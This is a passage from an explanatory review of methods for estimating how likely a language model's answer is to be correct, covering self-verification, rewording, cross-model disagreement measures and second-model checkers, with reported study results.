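The summed baseline is much harder to beat. On TruthfulQA, it ranked answers better than self-verification for all five models, without a second call to the model. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification had the higher AUROC for three models, but this didn't always mean fewer mistakes. When Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its risk was 27.1% with self-verification and 23.5% with the summed baseline. When it answered only the top 50%, self-verification did better, with a risk of 12.1% against 14.8%. The results are probably mixed because the summed baseline also chose better answers. Phalod applied self-verification only to answers chosen by the averaged baseline, so we don't know how well it would work on others.

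The large gain in ranking came with worse calibration. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, ECE rose from 0.166 with the averaged baseline to 0.239 with self-verification. Refitting the scores could reduce this error.

Small changes in wording sometimes mattered too. A second version of the prompt changed only the opening sentence, which now presented the task as an audit. On TruthfulQA, this raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 but barely changed Qwen-7B's.

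### Slips and false beliefs

Phalod suggests that a model may recognize weak reasoning but still fail to notice that a fluent answer is false. If a model works out 17 × 24 as 398, a second attempt may well give the correct 408. But if it has learned the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it will probably rely on that claim when it checks the answer. This would explain why self-verification did better on ARC-Challenge than on TruthfulQA. However, the two question sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

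Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the idea more directly. They gave four open models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to every question that a model got wrong. If all the samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, they counted it as a repeated error. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from repeated errors, and from errors that varied. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two question sets:

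| Score | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Agreement is bound to fail on repeated errors, since these are by definition the errors with perfect agreement. P(True) also became much less reliable on them, as one would expect if the same mistakes affect both answering and judging, but it usually still did better than guessing. Its lowest score was 0.53, for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions.

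As models improve, repeated errors may also make up a growing share of their errors. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or even slightly more. These models date from 2024 and had 1 to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's models.

Some evidence doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and facts. Yeom and colleagues tested P(True) on ten open models and found an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, but only 0.69 on multiple-choice exam questions. This may be because many wrong trivia answers are guesses, and self-checking often detects guesses even when it misses errors the model makes with confidence.

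*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found the opposite problem. Questions about a table should give a model many chances to make slips, such as reading the wrong row, yet P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 in three models. For Google's Gemini, it was 0.507, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.812. A one-word verdict gives a model no room to reread the table and redo the work. It is therefore plausible that rechecking catches slips better than false beliefs, and there is some direct support for this, but only from small, older models. None of these studies sorted a current reasoning model's errors into slips and false beliefs.

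P(True) can detect some errors that agreement misses, so it makes sense to combine them. Ding tried this on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, ranking the answers by agreement, stated confidence and P(True) and averaging the three ranks. ECE fell from 0.30 for agreement alone to 0.13, but the rank correlation with correctness hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.30. The better calibration may be partly a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 for any model, and GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of the GPQA questions right. For a model with 90% accuracy, the same scores would be far too low.

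### Written audits and working backwards

A written check lets the model redo some of the work. In mathematics, it can work forwards through the solution or backwards from the answer. *ProgCo* (2025) describes working backwards as assuming the answer and some of the known conditions, then testing whether another condition holds. Suppose Ana buys eight items for $30, pens cost $3 and notebooks cost $5, and a model answers that she bought four notebooks. Four notebooks and four pens would cost $32, so we can tell that the answer is wrong without finding the mistake or looking at the original solution.

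This method can accept an incomplete answer, because such an answer may still meet every condition. If the task is to find all numbers whose square is 9, the answer 3 passes the test, but −3 is missing. A forward audit can catch this. The model lists the main claims in its solution, then checks whether each follows from the problem and the earlier claims, and whether the solution covers everything the problem requires. But when the solution is long, the model has many chances to make mistakes in the audit itself.

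*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) combines the two by requiring the same solution to pass both checks. If it fails one, the model revises the solution and both checks start again, up to a limit of four checks in all. Separate software does the exact algebra and arithmetic. The researchers tested the method on 170 competition problems, with models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticizes its solution and rewrites it. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out extended reasoning before it answered.

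| Model | No check | Self-Refine | Backward | Forward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 88.8 | 83.5 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 50.6 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
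| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
| Average | 45.6 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

On average, both checks together did better than either alone. They corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong. But the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking, gained nothing. Out of 170 problems, it got one more right with the backward check alone and four fewer with the forward check. Self-Refine and three similar written self-review methods each lowered its score by four to twelve problems.

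The biggest gains were in models that answered without thinking first. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 22.9% to 70.6%, but turning on its thinking mode at low effort was enough to raise it to 50.6%. Much of the benefit may come from letting the model reason and use a calculator rather than from the different perspective. Zou and colleagues limited the number of rounds for each method but did not give all methods the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

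The study also measures accuracy, not confidence, so it doesn't show how likely an answer is to be right once it has passed the check. Mathematical problems are unusually easy to check backwards because they state conditions that an answer must meet, while a question about who painted a picture states almost none.

### Rewording and translating the question

Another approach is to reword the question instead of inspecting the answer. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses five wordings to ask for the same fact and describes three ways to turn the results into a confidence score. The first averages the model's confidence in the chosen answer over the five wordings, the second takes the share of wordings that produced that answer, and the third uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If three wordings give Paris and two give Lyon, the share for Paris is 0.6. If the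 other two give Lyon and Nice instead, the share is still 0.6, but the entropy is higher, so the entropy-based confidence is lower.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal position bias that repeating the question in the same order cannot. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Some of their apparent confidence in the original test, which repeated each question 50 times in the same order, therefore came from a bias toward certain positions.

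An answer can stay the same under every rewording and still be wrong, though. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category, "biased". Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that varied prompts don't raise the limit on what majority voting can achieve, because the errors remain just as correlated.

Direct comparisons with other confidence scores are not very encouraging either. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven baselines on five models that answer questions about images. The two strongest baselines both used a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The other five included P(True) and a method that averages confidence over several wordings.

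Translating a question changes its wording more radically, but it also changes how well the model can answer. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, put the same factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. It got 38% right in English but 14% in Japanese. If a correct English answer gets a lower confidence score because the Japanese answer differs, the score may reflect the model's weaker Japanese rather than the reliability of its English answer.

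One can avoid this problem by translating only the request for a verdict and leaving the question and answer unchanged. Yeom and colleagues did this in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The language of the request changed average AUROC by at most 0.02 on each question set and ECE by up to 0.04. Individual scores could change much more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 when the request was in English or French, but less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The models had to reply with the English words "True" or "False", which may have contributed to the differences.

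Averaging the verdicts over several languages might reduce the effect of such accidents, but Yeom and colleagues compared the languages without combining them. Kyriakou and colleagues' results suggest that the verdicts would not be fully independent. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its French answers were correct. In other languages, it often worked nearly as well as a classifier trained on those languages. The internal signs of a doubtful answer are therefore partly shared across languages, and a falsehood that produces no such signs in French may well produce none in English.

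## What does a second model's answer add?

A second model may not share the answering model's mistake. Tan and colleagues collected questions on which a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A larger model from Meta consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. If the second model answers the question from scratch, comparing the two answers can therefore reveal an error that repeated sampling from one model would miss.

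*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of this check. In its example, a model repeatedly answers that 3691 is not a prime number, though it is. The same model gives the right answer when the question is worded differently, and so does a second model. The method, also called SAC3, rewords the question ten times and asks both models the new versions. GPT-3.5 then checks whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. It compares pairs because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The original answer is more doubtful when more of the new pairs differ from the original.

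The second model improved on rewording alone for one set of questions but not for another. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, repeated samples from GPT-3.5 gave an AUROC of 0.742. Rewording the question raised it to 0.813, and having the open model Guanaco-33B answer the reworded questions raised it to 0.880. On 250 questions that people had typed into Google, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but having Guanaco-33B answer the reworded questions gave only 0.727. In a third test, on where US senators went to college, the second models often declined to answer. With a fixed threshold, Guanaco-33B caught only 46% of the false answers, while rewording caught 97%.

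### How much can one model's samples reveal?

A better formula might have extracted enough information from GPT-3.5's own answers to make the second model unnecessary. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility by estimating the best result that any formula could achieve.

Ten answers were sampled for each question. A small language model then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer implied every other, producing a 10 × 10 matrix of entailment scores.

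One of their questions was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The right answer is Chris Rea, but Meta's Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks in nine samples and Chris Rea in one. If matching names scored exactly 1 and different names 0, then 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82 of the matrix's 100 cells would be ones, counting each answer's comparison with itself. The average score would be 0.82, and the average distance between answers would be 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The measured distance was 0.183, which is low even though nine of the ten answers were wrong.

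Several methods besides average distance reduce the same matrix to one number. Semantic entropy groups answers that have the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Other methods treat the answers as points in a network and calculate how tightly the points are connected.

Xue and colleagues estimated the most that any of these methods could achieve by training a small neural network to predict from the matrix whether the model's answer was wrong. Unlike the existing formulas, the network learned from examples with known outcomes. They tested it on separately drawn samples, using three answering models and two sets of questions. In each case, the best existing method performed almost as well as the network. The best method varied, but the simple average distance was consistently among the stronger ones.

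This ceiling applies only to methods that use the matrix alone. The matrix leaves out the question and the wording of the answers, so a method that uses both, such as P(True), could exceed the ceiling. The estimate of the ceiling may also be too low, because a different network might have found patterns that this one missed. But if a network trained on the right outcomes barely beats a simple average, a cleverer formula is unlikely to help much. The reanalysis of Ding's data showed that taking more samples doesn't solve the problem either.

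### Comparing two models' samples

Xue and colleagues then added answers from a second model, Mixtral-8x7B. On the song question, it named Chris Rea all ten times. They compared each of Llama's answers with each of Mixtral's, which gave a second 10 × 10 matrix. Only Llama's single "Chris Rea" matches Mixtral's answers, so ideally ten of the 100 cells would be 1 and the rest 0, for an average distance of 0.90. The measured distance was 0.922, probably because some of Mixtral's answers added details, such as the album title, that Llama's answer didn't imply.

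If the second model were always right, the average of the second matrix would be the share of the answering model's samples that are right, which is 10% in this example. A real second model makes mistakes, so the average is a less reliable guide to correctness, but Xue and colleagues found that it was still informative.

Training the network on both matrices raised its AUROC clearly above the ceiling for one model's samples. The network's input didn't include how well the second model's answers agreed with one another, so the improvement came from comparing the two models.

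A weighted average of the two distances did almost as well as the trained network:

D = (1 − λ) × D_self + λ × D_cross

D_self is the average distance among the answering model's own samples, D_cross is the average distance to the second model's samples, and λ is the weight on the second model. With equal weights, the song answer's distance would be 0.5 × 0.183 + 0.5 × 0.922 = 0.55.

The gain depended on the question set. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest improvement in AUROC over self-consistency averaged 0.10 on SQuAD (a general-knowledge set), 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions (the Google searches). These figures come from a version that saves compute by querying the second model only when self-consistency is neither high nor low, but its results were generally close to the new ceiling.

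Llama-3-70B was the strongest of the five models, but on TriviaQA a weaker model's answers still made its errors easier to detect. An intermediate value of λ worked best in that case. This makes sense because a weak model will often disagree with a correct answer, so its disagreement is useful evidence but not enough on its own.

### A measure with two parts

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar measure that needs no weight and can use several other models. It starts from two reasons to doubt an answer. The model might answer differently if asked again (aleatoric uncertainty), or it might be the wrong model to ask (epistemic uncertainty). Plainer names for these are "uncertainty within the model" and "uncertainty between models".

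Both depend on how similar two answers are in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is close to 1 when their embeddings nearly match. If S_self is the average similarity between two answers from the answering model, then:

U_within = 1 − S_self

This is self-consistency turned upside down, so a model that always gives the same answer has zero uncertainty within it.

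For the other part, Hamidieh and colleagues imagine an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution of responses to the question. If the answering model were ideal, its answers would be as similar to the ideal model's answers as they are to one another. The further their similarity to the ideal model's answers falls below S_self, the less suitable the answering model is for the question.

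Nobody has an ideal model, so they use the average of several other models instead. If S_cross is the average similarity between the answering model's answers and theirs, then:

U_between = S_self − S_cross

This step assumes the other models, taken together, are a reasonable substitute for the ideal one. If they all share the answering model's false belief, S_cross will be high and the measure will miss the error. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore use models of similar ability from different developers. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried many approaches that were more complex, but this one worked best.

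The total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts:

U_total = (1 − S_self) + (S_self − S_cross) = 1 − S_cross

S_self cancels, so the total is the average dissimilarity between the answering model's answers and those of the other models. Suppose a model's own answers are almost identical, with a self-similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to other models' answers is only 0.40. Uncertainty within the model is 0.05, uncertainty between models is 0.55, and the total is 0.60. If the self-similarity were 0.70, each part would be 0.30 and the total would still be 0.60.

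With one other model, this is the same formula as Xue and colleagues' cross-model distance, except that Hamidieh and colleagues mainly measure similarity with embeddings. Dividing it into two parts shows where the disagreement comes from but doesn't affect the final score.

The uncertainty between models can be negative. Suppose a model answers Paris six times out of ten and Lyon four times, while all the other models always answer Paris. If matching answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, S_self is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and S_cross is 0.60. The uncertainty between models is 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, which is hard to interpret on its own. The total uncertainty is easier to interpret, because it is 0.40, the share of the model's answers that disagree with the other models.

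In the experiments, self-consistency seems not to have cancelled out completely, because the pool of five models appears to include the answering model itself. Self-consistency would then keep a weight of one fifth. With the similarities of 0.95 and 0.40 from the earlier example, the average over the pool would be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51, and the total uncertainty would be 0.49 instead of 0.60.

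Giving the two parts unequal weights made little difference. Hamidieh and colleagues tried nine weightings on each task, and none improved the average AUROC by more than 0.025 over the plain sum. Slight gains came from giving self-consistency more weight on TriviaQA and less weight on HotpotQA.

Subtracting the total from 1 gives a confidence score, but not necessarily a calibrated one. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how well the total ranks answers and how well it works for deciding when to abstain, but not its expected calibration error. A user who needs a probability would have to recalibrate the scores.

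### Results on ten tasks

The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each took a turn as the answering model. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, to keep the number of samples equal. A larger Llama model marked the answers against reference answers, and its marks matched GPT-4o's on 98 of the 100 checked.

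The table gives averages over the five answering models. The last three columns are AUROCs for within-model uncertainty (the self-consistency baseline), between-model uncertainty, and total uncertainty.

| Task | Accuracy | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 63% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 95% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
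| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 94% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 50% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 52% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 53% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 37% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
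| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 74% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total beat self-consistency on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation, while GSM8K and TruthfulQA gained only 0.03 and 0.02. The total was better in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task. Five of the eight exceptions involved Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, for example, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 with self-consistency to 0.63 with the total. When the other models are weaker, they will often disagree with a correct answer.

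The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the three largest. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per task, and each model got between 29 and 42 of the HotpotQA questions wrong. AUROC rose for all five models, by 0.10 to 0.20. The gain on CoQA is less certain because each model made only three to seven mistakes. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 based on five wrong answers and 95 right ones has a margin of error of about ±0.24. Half of the average gain on CoQA came from one model, Mistral-7B, which gave five wrong answers and whose AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.82. The translation result is also based on few mistakes, three to nine per model.

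When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all models and tasks, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746, about half the average gain within a task. A system that applies one threshold to many kinds of questions may therefore benefit less than the results on the best tasks suggest.

Better ranking also had only a modest effect on accuracy when models abstained on the most uncertain questions. If a model answered the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, its average accuracy was 66.2% with self-consistency and 69.2% with the total. On TriviaQA, the figures were 69.0% and 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was lower with the total, at 73.0% compared with 75.0% for self-consistency.

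The test most relevant to confident mistakes pooled the tasks and covered only the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty within the model, all of which would pass a self-consistency check. In this group, uncertainty between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was much weaker among answers on which the model was already inconsistent. This pattern conflicts with Xue and colleagues' rule of skipping the second model when self-consistency is high.

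Asking more models also helped more than asking one model more often. On TriviaQA, five samples from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.74, and 20 samples raised it only to 0.77. One sample from each of the five models gave 0.89. These figures are safer to compare with one another than with the main table, because the two sources disagree on the total's AUROC for this task with two samples per model. This comparison gives 0.87, and the main table gives 0.82.

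Self-consistency isn't always the strongest single-model method. Hamidieh and colleagues compared the total with 15 other scores, using Mistral-7B on eight of the tasks. The total had the highest average AUROC, 0.72, and the best of the other scores averaged 0.64. But on four of the eight tasks, at least one single-model score did better than the total. The widest gap was on GSM8K, where the total reached 0.61 and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples from the same model, reached 0.77.

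The measure also helped with two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, though 0.58 is still not much better than guessing. There is less evidence for newer models. Wang and Zhang compared confidence methods on newer models but did not test SAC3 or the measures of Xue and Hamidieh.

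### Why one right answer matters

Comparing answers works best when models agree if they are right and disagree if they are wrong. Factual questions often meet both conditions. For example, a song has one original singer, so models that know the name will give the same answer, but there are many wrong names, so models that guess may give different ones.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured how well their tasks fit this description. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If they get the same 60 right, the overlap is complete, and choosing the better model for each question would not raise accuracy. If both are right on only 30 questions, at least one is right on 90, so the overlap is 30/90 = 0.33. Choosing the better model for each question would then raise accuracy from 60% to 90%.

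Across the tasks, the measure of uncertainty between models ranked answers better when the models succeeded on more of the same questions (correlation 0.72), and worse when there was more to gain from choosing the better model (correlation −0.72). If each model is good at different things, a correct answer from one will often differ from the mistakes of the others, and the measure will treat it as doubtful. The correlations come from only about ten tasks, including CoQA and translation, where the AUROCs are imprecise.

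Summaries meet neither condition. Two good summaries of the same article can emphasize different facts, so their embeddings may differ. The models also succeeded on different articles. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote an acceptable summary 48% of the time, and the other four models did so 12% to 20% of the time. Qwen's good summaries were therefore often compared only with poor ones. Its AUROC for uncertainty between models was 0.31, meaning the measure usually assigned more uncertainty to its good summaries than to its bad ones.

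The total did much better on Qwen's summaries, with an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as self-consistency. The likely reason is that uncertainty between models is S_self − S_cross, so it rises when a model's own answers are more alike. If consistent summaries tend to be good, as Qwen's did, this measure rates good summaries as more uncertain. S_self cancels in the total, which largely removes the problem. On average over the five models, uncertainty between models was almost useless for summaries, with an AUROC of 0.53, but the total still improved on self-consistency, from 0.60 to 0.71. It is therefore better to rely on the total than on uncertainty between models alone.

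Math problems have one right answer but many ways of writing out the solution. The measure compares whole solutions, so two that reach the same result by different methods can look different, and two that differ only in the last line may look almost identical. Comparing just the final numbers would avoid both problems. TruthfulQA is also difficult because several models may have learned the same misconception and therefore agree on it.

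The similarity measure matters for short answers too. "Elkie Brooks is the original singer" and "Chris Rea is the original singer" contradict each other, but their embeddings may be fairly similar because they share a topic and most of their words. An entailment model can detect the contradiction. When Hamidieh and colleagues used one instead of embeddings on TriviaQA, the average AUROC of the total rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while that of self-consistency stayed at 0.77. The gain from the other models therefore roughly doubled.

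Long texts can be compared in smaller pieces. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) introduces *FINCH-ZK*, a method in which several models respond to the same request. A judge model uses their responses to look for errors in individual parts of the original text, and another model corrects the parts it flags. This way, two summaries that include different facts need not count as contradicting each other. The judge can still be wrong, and a claim that appears in only one response remains hard to assess.

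### Reading the answer without writing another

A second model can also assess an answer without producing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the proposed answer, then record the probability it would have given to each token. Their score, called cross-model perplexity, measures how surprising the answer is to the second model:

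Perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the second model's probability for each token in the answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the perplexity is 1.13. If the last probability were 0.05, the perplexity would be 3.03. In one example, Llama-3-8B generates an answer that gives 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns 1942 a low probability.

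On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the answering model's own token probabilities. It did less well on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.77 when Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. The second model's token probabilities, like the answering model's, depend on an answer's wording as well as its truth. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that comparing newly written answers can rank answers better, but they estimate that it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

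## Which model makes a good checker?

A second model can also read a proposed answer and judge whether it is right. This checker may be useful because it is better at the task than the answering model, or because it makes different mistakes. If ability matters more, the strongest model available should be the best checker, even of its own work. If making different mistakes matters more, a weaker model from another developer may do better.

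### What a verdict is worth

Two rates describe a checker. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones, which is 54. If it also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong ones, which is 12, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 82%. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, only 54 of 78 are right, or 69%. The share of accepted answers that are right is the checker's precision:

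Precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

Here a is the answering model's accuracy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract that accuracy to get the "verifier gain":

Verifier gain = precision − a

A checker's gain is an estimate of how much accuracy would rise if a system kept sampling answers until the checker accepted one. The gain is 22 percentage points for the first checker and 9 for the second. Lu and colleagues tried this kind of repeated sampling with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, and the gain predicted the actual improvement well.

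Precision can also serve as a confidence score. An answer that the first checker accepts should get a score of 0.82. Six of the 34 answers it rejects are right, so a rejected answer should get 0.18.

Verifier gain doesn't measure how many right answers the checker rejects. A checker that accepts 45% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones has the same gain of 22 points, but it accepts 33 answers instead of 66. That halves the coverage of a system that can't sample again. AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65, since for yes-or-no verdicts it is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Plain accuracy is a worse guide than either. If the answering model is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, even though its gain is zero.

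*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports measured error rates. On one set of math problems, a language model accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones. If the answering model were right 60% of the time, 79% of the answers this checker accepted would be right. A specialized math checker accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Researchers had made those wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so they may have been easier to spot than natural mistakes. Some checkers also accept answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time.

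### Does the checker need to be stronger?

Models that answer better usually judge better too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models on pairs of answers of which exactly one was right. Across the models, accuracy in choosing the right answer correlated with accuracy in answering, at 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the subject.

But a stronger checker can be only modestly better. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had graded. They scored each model by averaging the share of valid proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. This average, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no verdicts, ranged from 77% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

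Most of that gap came from flawed proofs, which the four open models accepted 13 percentage points more often than the two frontier models did. The two groups rejected valid proofs about equally often. Sometimes an open model repeated a flawed step as if it were sound. Other times it supplied an argument that the proof was missing and gave the proof credit for it.

Better prompts closed much of the gap. Naik and colleagues checked each proof twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepted it only if at least eight checks were favorable. One prompt made use of the models' tendency to fill holes by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial. On one set of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than either frontier model scored with a single prompt. But strict step-by-step instructions made the models reject valid proofs and lowered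 the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by as much as 27 points.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) also suggests that a checker may not need to match the strongest solvers. When three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems, they were nearly always more accurate at judging steps than at writing them. This is a weak test, though, because a checker that accepted every step would be exactly as accurate as the solver.

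When the second model only reads the answer and supplies probabilities, it often needs to be more accurate than the answering model, not just different from it. Gorbett and Jana also tried a score based on how uncertain the second model was about each next token as it read. Among models of similar size, this score beat the answering model's own uncertainty only when the second model was clearly more accurate. OLMo-7B got 39% of questions right, and its own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77. Using Mistral-7B, which got 66% right, as the reader raised this to 0.88. For Mistral's own answers, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.75 when the reader was Llama-3-8B, which was about as accurate. For tiny answering models, even a far more accurate reader's score did no better than the answering model's own uncertainty.

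*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested newer models on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, and two Gemini 2.5 models. Song scored them with F1, which balances errors found against false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 32%, Claude 29% and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash 24%, but neither difference from Claude was statistically significant. Claude did best on code, while every outside reviewer beat it on tutorials.

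One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review of each item together found 57% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 43%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, which is not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because the software matched each finding to a description in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

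A checker that is weaker overall can be right when the stronger model is wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) looks at factual questions on which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 disagreed and one of them was right. Gemini was right more often on every question set, but GPT-5.4 was right in a substantial share of the disagreements.

### Checking relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues tested how much differences between models help with checking. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including 21 fully trained models and 16 base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The nine question sets covered school and competition math, common sense, graduate-level science, two groups of exam subjects, and three kinds of generated puzzles. They prompted the checker to act as a teacher grading a student and to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

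The finished models checked their own answers, those from other models in their family, and those from other families. On average, the gain was smallest for their own answers and largest for answers from other families. This is partly because models that were better at answering accepted wrong answers from themselves or their family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Training models to reason had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35% on average and made them better at checking other families' answers, but they also accepted their own wrong answers more often.

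Reasoning models may also gain little from a self-check because they have already checked their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword search is a crude measure of self-checking, but the explanation fits the BiVerify tests, in which the strongest reasoning model gained nothing from further checks.

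Similarity also mattered between models from different families. Lu and colleagues used embeddings to compare the written solutions of 108 such pairs. When two models' solutions were more alike, the checker accepted more of the solver's wrong answers, and the gain from checking was smaller.

The gain was also larger for math problems, Sudoku and 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) than for questions that require knowledge. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes some searching, but checking one only requires looking for repeated numbers, and there is no similar shortcut for checking factual answers. Matrix multiplication is a calculation, but the gain was smaller than for the puzzles, probably because the obvious way to check the result is to redo the multiplication.

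These results don't isolate the effect of model family, because each checker judged different answers in each condition. A strong model's answers leave little room for improvement. The checker from the first example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, adds 22 points to accuracy when the model is right 60% of the time, but only 6 points when it is right 90% of the time. A strong model's wrong answers also come mostly from hard questions, where other checkers might also fail.

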